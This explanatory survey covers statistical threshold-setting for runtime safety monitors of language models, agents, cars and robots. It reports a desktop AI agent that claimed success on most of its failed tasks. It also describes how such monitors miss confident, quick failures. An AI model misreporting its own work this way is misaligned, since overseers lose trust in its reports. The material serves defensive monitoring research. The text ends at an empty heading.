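*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that check a language model's answer while the model is still writing it. A second model scores the answer after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold. A safe answer counts as one false alarm if any of its steps triggers the monitor. The developers calibrate the threshold on complete answers that people or another model labelled as safe.

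The paper compares two rules for choosing the threshold. Control on average, known as conformal risk control, adds one imaginary false alarm to the record. If the monitor flags *k* of *n* safe answers, the threshold is acceptable when

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted false alarm rate. Control with high probability instead requires an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate to be at most ε. In both cases, the designer chooses the most sensitive threshold that passes, in order to catch as many unsafe answers as possible.

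Suppose the permitted rate is 5% and the developers have 99 safe answers. Control on average allows 4 false alarms, because (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) is exactly 5%. Control with high probability allows only 1, if the designer uses a Clopper-Pearson bound with 95% confidence. The bound is 4.7% for one false alarm and 6.2% for two. The two thresholds differ in what they deliver:

| | Control on average | Control with high probability |
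|---|---|---|
| False alarms allowed among 99 safe answers | 4 | 1 |
| Average true false alarm rate | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that the true rate is above 5% | 44% | 4% |

The threshold that controls the false alarm rate on average will exceed the limit in nearly half of all calibrations, though usually not by much. The stricter threshold rarely exceeds it, but on average produces less than half of the permitted false alarms and so misses more unsafe answers than necessary. More data narrows the gap between the two thresholds. With 999 safe answers, the first rule allows 49 false alarms and the stricter one allows 38.

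Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound in place of Clopper-Pearson. Their bound also works for losses with any value between 0 and 1, but it is looser for yes-or-no outcomes. At 95% confidence, it would allow no false alarms among the 99 answers.

### Mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations

In the first experiments, the monitor had to catch wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The monitor's score came from a model trained to judge each step of a solution. Schirmer and colleagues compared their two thresholds with two versions of e-valuator, a more complex method that learns how the scores of right and wrong answers develop and runs a statistical test at every step.

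Both simple thresholds kept false alarms within their guarantees, but one version of e-valuator exceeded its limit on Mistral's answers when the limit was 5% or 10%. A monitor's power is the share of unsafe answers it catches. As expected, control on average had more power than control with high probability, and both were broadly competitive with e-valuator. When the simple thresholds caught a wrong solution, they raised the alarm about halfway through, much earlier than e-valuator did. An early alarm saves computation and leaves the user with less wrong text to read.

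The same comparison on harmful content used two collections. One contained single exchanges, scored by a model trained on similar data to recognise harm word by word. The other contained longer conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, scored by Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. All the monitors controlled false alarms on both collections. The simple thresholds had the highest power on the single exchanges, where they caught nearly all the harmful cases. One version of e-valuator had the highest power on the longer conversations, though no monitor reached 80% there. The simple thresholds again gave earlier alarms.

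Either rule can instead cap the miss rate if designers calibrate only on unsafe answers and choose the least sensitive threshold that passes. When Schirmer and colleagues did this for the mathematics problems, misses stayed within the limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms. The false alarm rate was higher for Claude than for Mistral. This may be because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes to calibrate on, and the ones it makes may be harder to spot.

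### Calibrating without failures

A false alarm guarantee requires no examples of failure, which is convenient for systems that usually succeed. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, monitored an AI agent that carries out tasks on a desktop computer. It failed 71 of 361 tasks, and in 64 of those it finished by claiming success, so its own reports were of little use as alarms. The monitor watches for signs such as unusual timing, unexpected screens and phrases that suggest a change of plan. Kumar and colleagues chose its thresholds using only successful runs, with exact binomial tests at 95% confidence:

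| Permitted false alarm rate | Observed false alarm rate | Failures caught | Typical warning before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 steps |

To check the guarantee, the researchers re-split the successful runs 200 times and tested each threshold on runs not used to choose it. The false alarm rate exceeded its limit in 2% to 6.5% of the splits, close to the intended 5%. The guarantee applies only to the agent used for calibration, and the false alarm rate tripled when the researchers used the same threshold on an agent with a different planning model.

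The table also shows that a cap on false alarms does little to guarantee safety. At the 5% limit, the monitor missed 72% of failures, and it would also have met the limit by never raising an alarm.

Some monitors continually adjust the threshold to keep the alarm rate on target. According to *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026), this controls the false alarm rate under any distribution shift. But a monitor that adapts to harmless changes will also adapt to a fault that develops slowly, so the fault can go unnoticed while the alarm rate stays on target.

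### No threshold can repair a poor score

Luo and colleagues replaced the score in their grasping test with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its guaranteed limit, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%, which made the monitor useless. A random score puts the monitor on the diagonal of the ROC plot, where catching 95% of failures means flagging about 95% of successes.

In the mathematics experiments, Schirmer and colleagues tried using the language model's own confidence in its least certain word at each step as a score, which takes almost no extra computation. With false alarms at about 30%, this score caught around half of Mistral's wrong solutions. The score from the separate judging model caught more than 90% at the same false alarm rate, and no choice of threshold could have closed that gap at that rate.

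Some hazards don't raise the score at all. Among the fire images that Sandireddy examined, the worst misses, including a tiny fire on the horizon and a faint plume in haze, scored zero because the detector found nothing suspicious in them. A threshold low enough to catch them would flag every image. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem. At the 10% limit, their monitor caught 61% of failures in tasks that involved several programs, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time. It caught none in document editing, where the agent typically finished quickly and confidently with the wrong result.

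A designer can test whether a score is good enough by setting limits on both false alarms and missed failures, then checking whether any threshold meets them. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* for robots that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They tested many thresholds and accepted only those that met both limits with 90% confidence. In 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the limits, no threshold passed. When one did, both limits held on new attempts at familiar tasks. An older method that controls only false alarms, and only on average, always produced a threshold but met its target in 57% to 71% of runs.

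With limits on both errors, the designer can also calculate a minimum for alarm precision. If a share π of situations is hazardous, the monitor catches at least a share β of them and the false alarm rate is at most α, then

alarm precision ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

The guaranteed minimum was between 58% and 71% for the robots, which failed often. The formula again gives 7% for the traffic-sign monitor, whose hazards are rare.

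### Why 5% and 95% need a reason

Many published monitors use round numbers, such as a false alarm rate of 5%, a detection rate of 95% or a confidence threshold of 0.5. These make methods easier to compare, but they come from statistical and programming habits, not from the needs of an application such as braking a car. The 5% level became customary after the statistician Ronald Fisher recommended it in the 1920s as a convenient limit for judging experiments.

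A fixed confidence threshold is the hardest to defend, because the same threshold can produce different miss rates in different models. At a threshold of 0.5, one of Sandireddy's fire detectors missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Reducing misses to 5% required a threshold of about 0.28 for the first detector and 0.42 for the second.

Fixing an error rate avoids that problem, but the frequency of alarms still depends on the task. In *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020) built a monitor that lists every label plausible at a chosen error rate and raises an alarm if there is more than one. At an error rate of 1%, one version raised alarms on 3.5% of German traffic signs. The same setting produced alarms on 63% of inputs for a small wall-following robot.

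Designers can also choose the smallest error rate at which the alarms disappear on a set of validation examples. This rate was 2.1% for the traffic signs and 14% for the robot, which then chose the wrong movement 16.5% of the time in testing. With this method, designers accept more risk when the classifier is weaker, but a safety limit should be based on how much risk is acceptable.

A default threshold can also allow too many false alarms for the fallback to be worth triggering. *RESCUE* (2026) describes a robot monitor with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, in tasks where acting on its alarms would have been worthwhile only if that rate were about 1% or less.

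To justify a limit on the false alarm rate, designers start from how the monitor will be used. Suppose a car passes 200 signs a day and its owner will tolerate one unnecessary slowdown a week. The false alarm rate can then be at most about 1 in 1,400, or 0.07%. A 5% rate would cause about ten unnecessary slowdowns a day. Guaranteeing the 0.07% rate on average takes at least 1,399 correctly read signs, and guaranteeing it with 95% confidence takes about 4,200.

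The same reasoning applies to misses. If the classifier misreads 0.5% of signs, the car misreads one a day, and a monitor that detects 95% of errors lets one through about every three weeks. That may be acceptable if the car also checks its speed against a map, but not if the sign is its only source for the speed limit.

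## How do false alarms add up when a monitor never stops watching?

A monitor that checks every camera image at 10 frames a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, far more than one that checks only the 200 signs a car might pass in a day. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame, it raises about 36 false alarms an hour if the frames are independent. At the customary 5%, it would raise 1,800. To raise only one false alarm in 100 hours of driving, it needs a rate of 1 in 3.6 million frames. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low takes about 300 hours of harmless driving without a single false alarm.

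### Several alarms in a row

Successive frames are not independent, so a shadow that sets off the monitor in one frame will probably do so in the next. If each false alarm has a 95% chance of continuing into the next frame, it lasts 20 frames on average. The monitor still flags 36 harmless frames an hour, but they form about 1.8 episodes.

Designers often require several alarms in a row before the fallback starts. How much this helps depends almost entirely on the correlation:

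| Alarms required in a row | False fallbacks, independent frames | False fallbacks, correlated frames | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 an hour | 1.8 an hour | none |
| 3 | 1 in 28,000 hours | 1.6 an hour | 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | practically never | 1.1 an hour | 0.9 seconds |

When frames are correlated, requiring three alarms in a row before falling back removes only a tenth of the false fallbacks, although a designer who assumed independence would expect it to solve the problem. The rule works well against random flicker in the monitor's score, but poorly when something that stays in view causes the false alarms, because it can trigger several in a row.

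Waiting for ten alarms in a row also delays the response to real hazards. A car at 50 km/h travels 12.5 metres in 0.9 seconds, and a hazard visible for only five frames cannot trigger ten alarms. Even if the monitor has a 99% chance of detecting the hazard in each frame, independently of the others, it has about a 10% chance of missing at least one of the first ten frames and having to restart the count. Designers can avoid guessing at the correlation between frames by replaying whole drives and counting false fallbacks per hour.

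### Rare hazards make most alarms false

Suppose one frame in 100,000 is hazardous, and the monitor detects 99% of hazardous frames and raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million frames, or about 278 hours of driving at 10 frames per second, the monitor catches 99 of the 100 hazardous frames. It also flags about 10,000 harmless frames. Alarm precision is therefore 99 out of roughly 10,100, or about 1%.

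Even a monitor that caught all 100 hazardous frames would still have a precision of only about 1%. For half of the alarms to be justified, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000, roughly the rate of hazards. Counting episodes instead of frames doesn't raise precision either if real hazards also last about 20 frames, because there are then about 5 real episodes and 500 false ones.

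A precision of 1% may be acceptable if each alarm only slows the car slightly, but it is a serious problem if a person has to respond to every alarm.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

The monitor described so far checks one frame at a time. A monitor can also track the classifier's error rate over weeks or months and raise an alarm if the classifier gets worse. This requires some labels, which may arrive late. For example, an employee might check a sample of each day's sign images.

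A team might run an ordinary statistical test on each day's sample and raise an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 0.05. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that the team will almost certainly see false alarms within a year, even if the model is perfectly stable. If the daily tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% after 14 days, and the team should expect about 18 in a year. The 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test with a sample size chosen in advance.

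False alarms still accumulate, though more slowly, when a monitor tests all the data collected so far instead of each day's data separately. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated a stream of results with a constant average and calculated an ordinary lower bound that should exceed that average at most 10% of the time. The bound met this limit when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, up to 1,000 results, the share of runs in which it had been too high at some point quickly passed 10%.

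One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks. To allow for endless checking, a designer can give half of the 10% to the first check, a quarter to the second and so on, but the twentieth check then gets only about 1 in 10 million. In the simulations, bounds calculated this way did not tighten as data accumulated. Shrinking the portions more slowly worked better but was still more cautious than necessary, because it didn't account for successive checks sharing most of their data.

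### Testing by betting

Sequential tests solve the problem by limiting the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. A common way to build one is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that all is well, at odds that yield no gain on average if the claim is true. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 can check after every observation, forever, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

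Suppose the claim is that the classifier misreads at most 1% of signs. Each misread sign multiplies the gambler's money by 5, and each correctly read sign multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. At an error rate of exactly 1%, the average factor is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1

The money reaches 20 if the classifier misreads 2 of the first 7 signs, 3 of the first 47 or 4 of the first 87, and so on. If the error rate has risen to 5%, there is about a two-thirds chance of an alarm within 87 signs. The gambler may also change the bet as results come in, provided each bet is fixed before the next result.

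The same bets give a lower bound on the error rate. The designer runs one gambler against each possible error rate, and the bound is the lowest rate whose gambler's money has not yet reached 20.

### Detecting harm instead of change

Podkopaev and Ramdas use such bounds to detect a rise in a deployed model's error rate. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Before release, the developers test the model on labelled data and calculate an upper bound *U* on its original error rate.
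2. They choose a tolerance ε, the largest increase that they are willing to ignore.
3. In operation, the monitor updates a lower bound *L* on the current error rate whenever labels arrive.
4. It raises an alarm when *L* > *U* + ε.

If *U* has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, and *L* has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. An alarm counts as false if the error rate has not risen by more than ε, even if the conditions have changed completely.

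Distance-based methods such as SafeML, by contrast, also react to harmless changes. For example, a classifier that separates two kinds of sign almost perfectly will keep doing so when one kind becomes more common. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that betting tests for any change in the data behaved much the same under a slow harmless drift as under a slow harmful one. The monitor in *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) instead limits alarms to harmful changes, raising one only when the decision in force has become inadequate by more than a set tolerance.

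In their first experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two overlapping classes in varying proportions. They calculated *U* from 1,000 labelled examples and set the tolerance at 5 percentage points. They then drew as many as 2,000 examples from the new conditions, in batches of 50, and repeated this 250 times for each of 20 mixtures of the classes. The more a shift raised the error rate, the more often the test detected it and the fewer examples it needed. Tests using bounds that adapt to the variability of the data detected more shifts, and sooner, than tests using bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality.

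They also tested a small neural network on handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They blurred the digits, drew zigzags across them or moved them sideways. Only the sideways movement was consistently harmful, though it would arguably trouble a human reader least. They then monitored a model that lists several possible labels for a small photograph and should include the right one at least 90% of the time. They added artificial fog to the photographs at three levels. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm. A monitor that raised alarms based on how different the images looked could have got both cases wrong.

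One weakness of the method is that when conditions drift, *L* bounds only the *average* error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. Suppose a classifier has misread 0.5% of 10,000 labelled signs and its error rate then jumps to 5%. The average takes about 2,900 more labelled signs to pass 1.5%, and allowing for chance makes the delay longer.

The other weakness is that testing on fewer images before release makes alarms rarer. With 5 errors in 1,000 test images, the 97.5% upper bound *U* is about 1.16%. If the tolerance ε is 1 percentage point, the monitor raises an alarm only if its lower bound on the error rate after release exceeds 2.16%. If the true error rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, the increase exceeds the tolerance, but the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. With 50 errors in 10,000 images, *U* falls to about 0.66%, and the monitor would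 eventually detect the same rise. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that designers can replace *U* + ε with a fixed limit, which removes this dependence on the original test.

### Average run length and detection delay

Engineers often use two other measures for a monitor that runs for years. The *average run length* is the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the time between a harmful change and the alarm. Raising the threshold lengthens both.

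To turn a sequential test into a detector of this kind, one can start a new test at every observation and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This also helps with late failures, because the newest tests leave out the long run of good results that came earlier. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that if each test's probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ observations. With δ at 0.1%, that minimum is 1,000 observations. To guarantee an average run length of 100 hours this way, the monitor that judges 10 frames a second would need a δ of about 3 in 10 million, the same figure as before.

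A monitor with an average run length of 100 hours is certain to raise a false alarm on a long enough drive. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) compares this with a stricter guarantee, that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. The paper proves that a monitor with the stricter guarantee takes longer to detect a shift the later it occurs. The delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the shift, even if the designer knows exactly what the data look like before and after.

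The monitor has to divide a fixed allowance for false alarms among all the times when a shift might begin. Farran's method divides it so that a bet starting at observation *t* can trigger the alarm on its own once its money reaches *t*(*t* + 1)/α. With α at 5%, that threshold is 40 for a bet that starts at the first observation and about 20 million for one that starts at the thousandth. Because money grows by multiplication, the later bet needs only about 4.6 times as many observations to reach its threshold.

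Many methods do worse than this. Liu and colleagues found that an earlier method's median detection delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal observations, because its bets had been losing money until then. Their own method keeps some money in reserve for later bets. Its delay was nearly the same for early and late shifts, and after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations it detected shifts two to five times faster than the older methods. It monitors a score computed from each input and needs no labels, so it detects any kind of change, including harmless ones.

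The stricter guarantee makes sense when a single false alarm would be very expensive, for instance if it led to a recall. If the alarm slows a car and then resets, a limit on false alarms per hour is usually enough and avoids the growing delay.

### When in doubt, continue or stop?

Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor raises an alarm only when the data show that the error rate is too high. The car in the earlier sections slows down unless the data show that the error rate is low enough. Both designs are conservative, but in opposite directions. The difference is clearest when both apply the same limit of 0.8% to the same evidence, checked once with 95% confidence:

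| Errors found | Lower bound | Upper bound | Alarm if the lower bound exceeds 0.8% | Alarm if the upper bound exceeds 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 0% | 3.0% | Continue | Stop |
| 5 in 1,000 | 0.20% | 1.05% | Continue | Stop |
| 50 in 10,000 | 0.39% | 0.63% | Continue | Continue |
| 120 in 10,000 | 1.03% | 1.4% | Stop | Stop |

The two monitors agree when data is plentiful, but when it is scarce, the one that uses the lower bound lets the system continue and the one that uses the upper bound stops it. If labels stop arriving, the lower-bound monitor will never trigger an alarm, however bad the classifier becomes. The absence of an alarm from this monitor is therefore weak evidence of safety. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) takes it to mean that the observations so far are consistent with the model.

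The upper bound suits decisions in which a wrong "continue" could cause serious harm at once and stopping is safe and causes little disruption. Whether to release a classifier is one such decision, and whether to act on its reading of a particular sign is often another. In these cases, the people who want to rely on the classifier should have to show that it is good enough.

The lower bound suits decisions to withdraw or retrain a system that has already passed a demanding test. These steps are expensive and slow, and the earlier test gives some reason to think the system is still sound. Designers can then reasonably require evidence that something has gone wrong before they act, provided that the harm done while evidence accumulates is tolerable. They can estimate that harm in advance. Suppose that staff label one in every 100 signs that a fleet reads, the error rate jumps to 5%, and the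 monitor needs 400 labelled signs to detect the change. By then the fleet has read 40,000 signs and misread about 2,000. If that is too many, the designers need more labels, a lower limit or a monitor that uses the upper bound.

A system can require a low upper bound before release and raise an alarm later if the lower bound becomes too high.

### Monitoring with few labels or none

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to cases such as credit scoring, where the right answer may not be known for years. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. Using labelled data from before release, they choose a cut-off for the predicted error that separates large errors from small ones as well as possible. After release, the monitor tracks the share of inputs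 whose predicted error is above the cut-off, subtracts the share that was wrongly above it in the labelled data, and raises an alarm if a lower bound on the result is too high.

The guarantee against false alarms depends on the share of inputs that the second model wrongly flags not rising, on average, after release. Nobody can check this without labels. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their experiments, but a shift that made easy inputs look difficult would break the guarantee.

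They compared this monitor with a simpler one that tracks the average predicted error. Across thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, their monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler one detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The second models were poor at predicting the exact size of an error, but the monitor only needs them to rank large errors above small ones. In a more realistic test, they trained models to predict incomes in one US state and used them in other states and later years. There, 98% of the monitor's alarms were justified, but it detected only 48% of the harmful shifts.

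A few labels remove the need for that assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples at each step. Another model supplies provisional labels for the unlabelled examples, and the true labels are used to correct that model's average error. The guarantee holds however bad the provisional labels are, as long as the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same conditions.

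In a test on increasingly noisy images, the average error rate passed its limit at about step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled examples did so at step 800. A monitor without any labels raised no alarm. In a test with a language model that answered questions, the error rate passed its limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labelled-only monitor at about step 530. The unlabelled examples therefore shortened the delay modestly, by about 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit on false alarms would lengthen the delays.

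### A monitor for learned safety certificates

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies betting to moving machines. A barrier certificate is a function that gives every state of a machine a danger score. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 outside the safe region, and it must not rise on average from one step to the next. If all this holds, a machine that starts with a score of 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving the safe region. But a function trained on data may be wrong, or may become wrong when conditions change.

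The monitor bets that the score will rise. If the certificate is valid, the chance of a false alarm is at most α in each run, so a robot that makes 100 runs a day with α at 5% could average five false alarms a day. Cao and colleagues point out that designers can divide α among the runs, but this makes the monitor less sensitive.

Designers can also adjust how much evidence the monitor requires early in a run before it raises an alarm. Requiring more prevents alarms over brief disturbances and keeps the guarantee, while requiring less weakens the guarantee. In tests with a valid certificate and α at 5%, the highest false alarm rate from any of 1,000 starting points was 0.1% when the monitor required more early evidence, 0.9% with the standard setting and 3.5% when it required less, for which the guaranteed limit rises to 13.6%.

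Cao and colleagues then tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by a model that turns images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults, such as rotating every command by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force, and locked the arm's joints after an alarm. These are the results for 180 runs with faults, with α at 10%:

| Monitor setting | Runs in which the arm left the safe region | Tasks completed |
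|---|---|---|
| No stop after an alarm | 83 | 12 |
| Patient | 65 | 12 |
| Standard | 40 | 10 |
| Impatient | 19 | 10 |

The impatient setting prevented most of the unsafe runs, but its guaranteed limit on false alarms is about 27% per run instead of 10%. It raised no alarms in 30 runs without faults, but that is too few runs to rule out a false alarm rate of almost 10%.

Some faults happened too fast for the monitor to catch at any setting. In several tasks, the arm left the safe region within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

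## What does an unnecessary fallback cost?

A false alarm rate gives the frequency of needless interruptions but not their price. A car that slows down for one sign loses a few seconds, while a car that stops and waits for help may lose the whole journey. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures that compare the whole system with and without its monitor:

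- **Safety gain** is the system's safety with the monitor minus its safety without it.
- **Residual hazard** is the safety the system would have if its classifier were perfect, minus its safety with the real classifier and the monitor.
- **Availability cost** is the useful work the system does without the monitor minus the work it does with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard the classifier causes without the monitor. The designer has to decide how to score safety and useful work, and the simplest way is to count right and wrong decisions. In the traffic-sign example, the classifier misread 5 of 1,000 signs, and the monitor caught 4 of them and raised 50 false alarms. Its safety gain is therefore 0.4%, its residual hazard 0.1% and its availability cost 5%. With this scoring, the measures add nothing to the miss rate and the false alarm rate, but they are more informative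 when the designer scores what happens to the car.

### One stop can end the journey

Guerin and colleagues tried both kinds of scoring in a driving simulator. A car drives along a city street until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if its detector finds someone just ahead. A monitor also stops the car if the image contrast falls too low or if detections in successive frames are inconsistent. The researchers ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each and added smoke, rain, sun flare and other faults to the images.

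| What the researchers scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors, frame by frame | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Accidents and driving time | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80% |

The monitor looks good when judged frame by frame. The detector was wrong in about a quarter of the frames, and the monitor caught three quarters of those errors at an availability cost of 6.5%. The second row, which covers whole simulations, is much less favourable. Without the monitor, the car hit the pedestrian in 15% of the simulations, about 8 of the 53. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but cut driving time by 80%.

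The losses in availability differ so much because the car never set off again after a stop. A false alarm in frame 44 is one wrong decision in 220, or 0.5%, but it loses the remaining 176 frames, or 80% of the run. A car that drove on after a second or two would lose far less, so the 80% does not predict the loss for real vehicles. The simulation also made the monitor look better by letting the car stop from one frame to the next. Only a collision with the pedestrian counted against safety, so a needless stop could not cause a crash with a vehicle behind.

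### When the fallback is more dangerous than carrying on

In another test by Guerin and colleagues, false alarms reduced safety. A drone over a city has lost track of its position and must land. A neural network labels every part of a camera image with categories such as road, building and tree, and proposes landing sites away from roads and buildings. The monitor checks each site again at full resolution and rejects any where it finds a road or building. If it rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, which may be above a road.

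The monitor caught 80.5% of the unsafe sites when each site was scored separately. The researchers then scored only the site where the drone would finally land, from 0 if it contained any road or building to 1 for the safest site. The safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212, so the monitor removed about a third of the hazard. On some images the safety gain was negative because the monitor rejected a good site and left the drone with a worse one.

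Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, compared this monitor with a stricter version that also rejects a site if the network hesitates between a safe and an unsafe label. In each cell, the figure for the standard monitor comes first:

| Images | Unsafe sites rejected | Good sites rejected | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 81.6% → 89.6% | 10.5% → 18.7% | 0.144 → 0.122 |
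| Changed brightness | 86.3% → 93.0% | 16.5% → 25.1% | 0.144 → 0.164 |
| Fog | 65.7% → 78.3% | 20.0% → 30.2% | 0.099 → 0.091 |
| Motion blur | 94.1% → 96.6% | 50.5% → 53.7% | 0.026 → 0.016 |
| Shifted pixels | 69.5% → 80.8% | 14.1% → 25.4% | 0.134 → 0.053 |
| Pixel trap (a sensor fault) | 85.8% → 90.3% | 17.0% → 26.3% | 0.087 → 0.055 |

The stricter monitor caught more unsafe sites in all six conditions but added less safety in five of them. Each row is based on only 70 images, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the drop in added safety with shifted pixels is large. Rejecting a site makes the drone safer only if the site is more likely to be dangerous than whatever the drone does instead. Suppose a parachute descent on the spot has a 40% chance of ending on a road or building. Rejecting a site with a 20% chance of being unsafe would then double the risk.

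Stopping a robot arm halfway through a task can be more hazardous than letting it finish. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a simulated arm begin a task and then handed control to a model trained not to complete it. This switch resembles a fallback, although no monitor was involved. The original model finished 99.7% of the tasks, and objects fell or similar incidents occurred in 12.1% of its runs. One of the retrained models finished only 11.7% of the tasks but had incidents in 27.5% of its runs. Training a model to move the arm back to its starting position reduced incidents to 4.1%. Liu and colleagues propose training the arm to stay still and keep its grip, and they recorded no incidents with this method. However, they chose only tasks for which holding still was known to be safe, so the result doesn't cover situations where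 it would be a poor response, such as when the arm is holding something over a flame.

*Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that planning for road vehicles often ends with the emergency stop. A vehicle can stop exactly as designed and still be in a place where the risk is unacceptable, and a remote operator must then decide what it should do next.

### Continue, recover or reset?

To put a price on an alarm, a researcher has to know what would have happened without it. On a real robot only one of the two outcomes ever occurs, but a simulation can be rewound. The experiments in *RESCUE* do this with two learned controllers that move objects with a robot arm on instruction. A program saves the complete state of the robot and its controller every 8 or 10 time steps. The researchers then restore each state several times and compare three responses:

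- **Continue.** The controller carries on as if no alarm had sounded.
- **Recover.** The arm freezes, sometimes lowers and opens its gripper, and backs away. The controller then resumes the task. The movement takes 20 or 30 steps.
- **Reset.** The robot abandons the attempt, and the task starts again from the beginning. The researchers calculate the cost of this response from their records without simulating it.

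One controller failed 66 attempts in its main test. In 14 of them, the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding from one or more saved states if it continued. With the recovery movement, the number rose to 33. But when the researchers weakened the controller by adding noise to its movements, the recovery movement lowered the number from 50 of 51 failures to 43. The value of an alarm therefore depends on how the robot responds as well as on its state.

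### The break-even false alarm rate

*RESCUE* also derives a limit on false alarms for monitors that trigger a reset. The unit of cost is one reset, and the limit is the false alarm rate at which the monitor costs exactly as much as it saves:

break-even rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *d* × *c* × (*T* − *t*) / (Δ + *C*)

These are the terms, with their values for a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for some time:

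| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of attempts that fail without a monitor | 13.7% |
| *d* | Share of failures that trigger an alarm | 87.9% |
| *c* | Cost of one time step | 0.00103 resets |
| *T* | Length of a failed attempt | 220 steps |
| *t* | Average time of the alarm in a failed attempt | step 133 |
| Δ | Cost of a false alarm before the new attempt begins | 0.944 resets |
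| *C* | Average cost of completing a task without a monitor | 0.297 resets |

The value of Δ is a little below 1 because interrupting an attempt saves some time. False alarms came at step 62 on average, in attempts that would have succeeded at step 116, so each saved 54 steps, worth 0.056 resets. After the reset, the robot has to complete the task from the beginning, which adds *C*. *C* includes the time and resets for any attempts that fail along the way.

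Of 1,000 attempts, about 137 fail, and the monitor raises an alarm in 121 of those. Each of these alarms saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, so together they save about 10.8 resets. A false alarm wastes 0.944 + 0.297, or about 1.24 resets. The savings therefore offset 8.7 false alarms among the 863 successful attempts, which gives a break-even false-alarm rate of 1.01%.

The monitor's actual false alarm rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms per 1,000 attempts. These added 78 resets, while the justified alarms saved 10.8. Per completed task, the monitor added 0.08 resets to the 0.30 needed without it, an increase of 28%. About 66% of its alarms were justified, which would be excellent for the traffic-sign monitor, but this monitor needed 93% to break even.

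Justified alarms save so little because a failed attempt ends in a reset anyway, and the alarm only makes it happen sooner. A false alarm, however, causes an unnecessary reset. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step could tolerate a false alarm rate of only 2.8% to 3.3% with this controller and 2.0% to 2.4% with the other.

These figures depend on how time is weighed against resets. The researchers assumed that the time taken by a typical successful attempt is equivalent to a tenth of a reset. When they gave wasted time more weight by raising this to half a reset, the monitor still lost more than it saved.

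### Aiming for 5% and getting 26.5%

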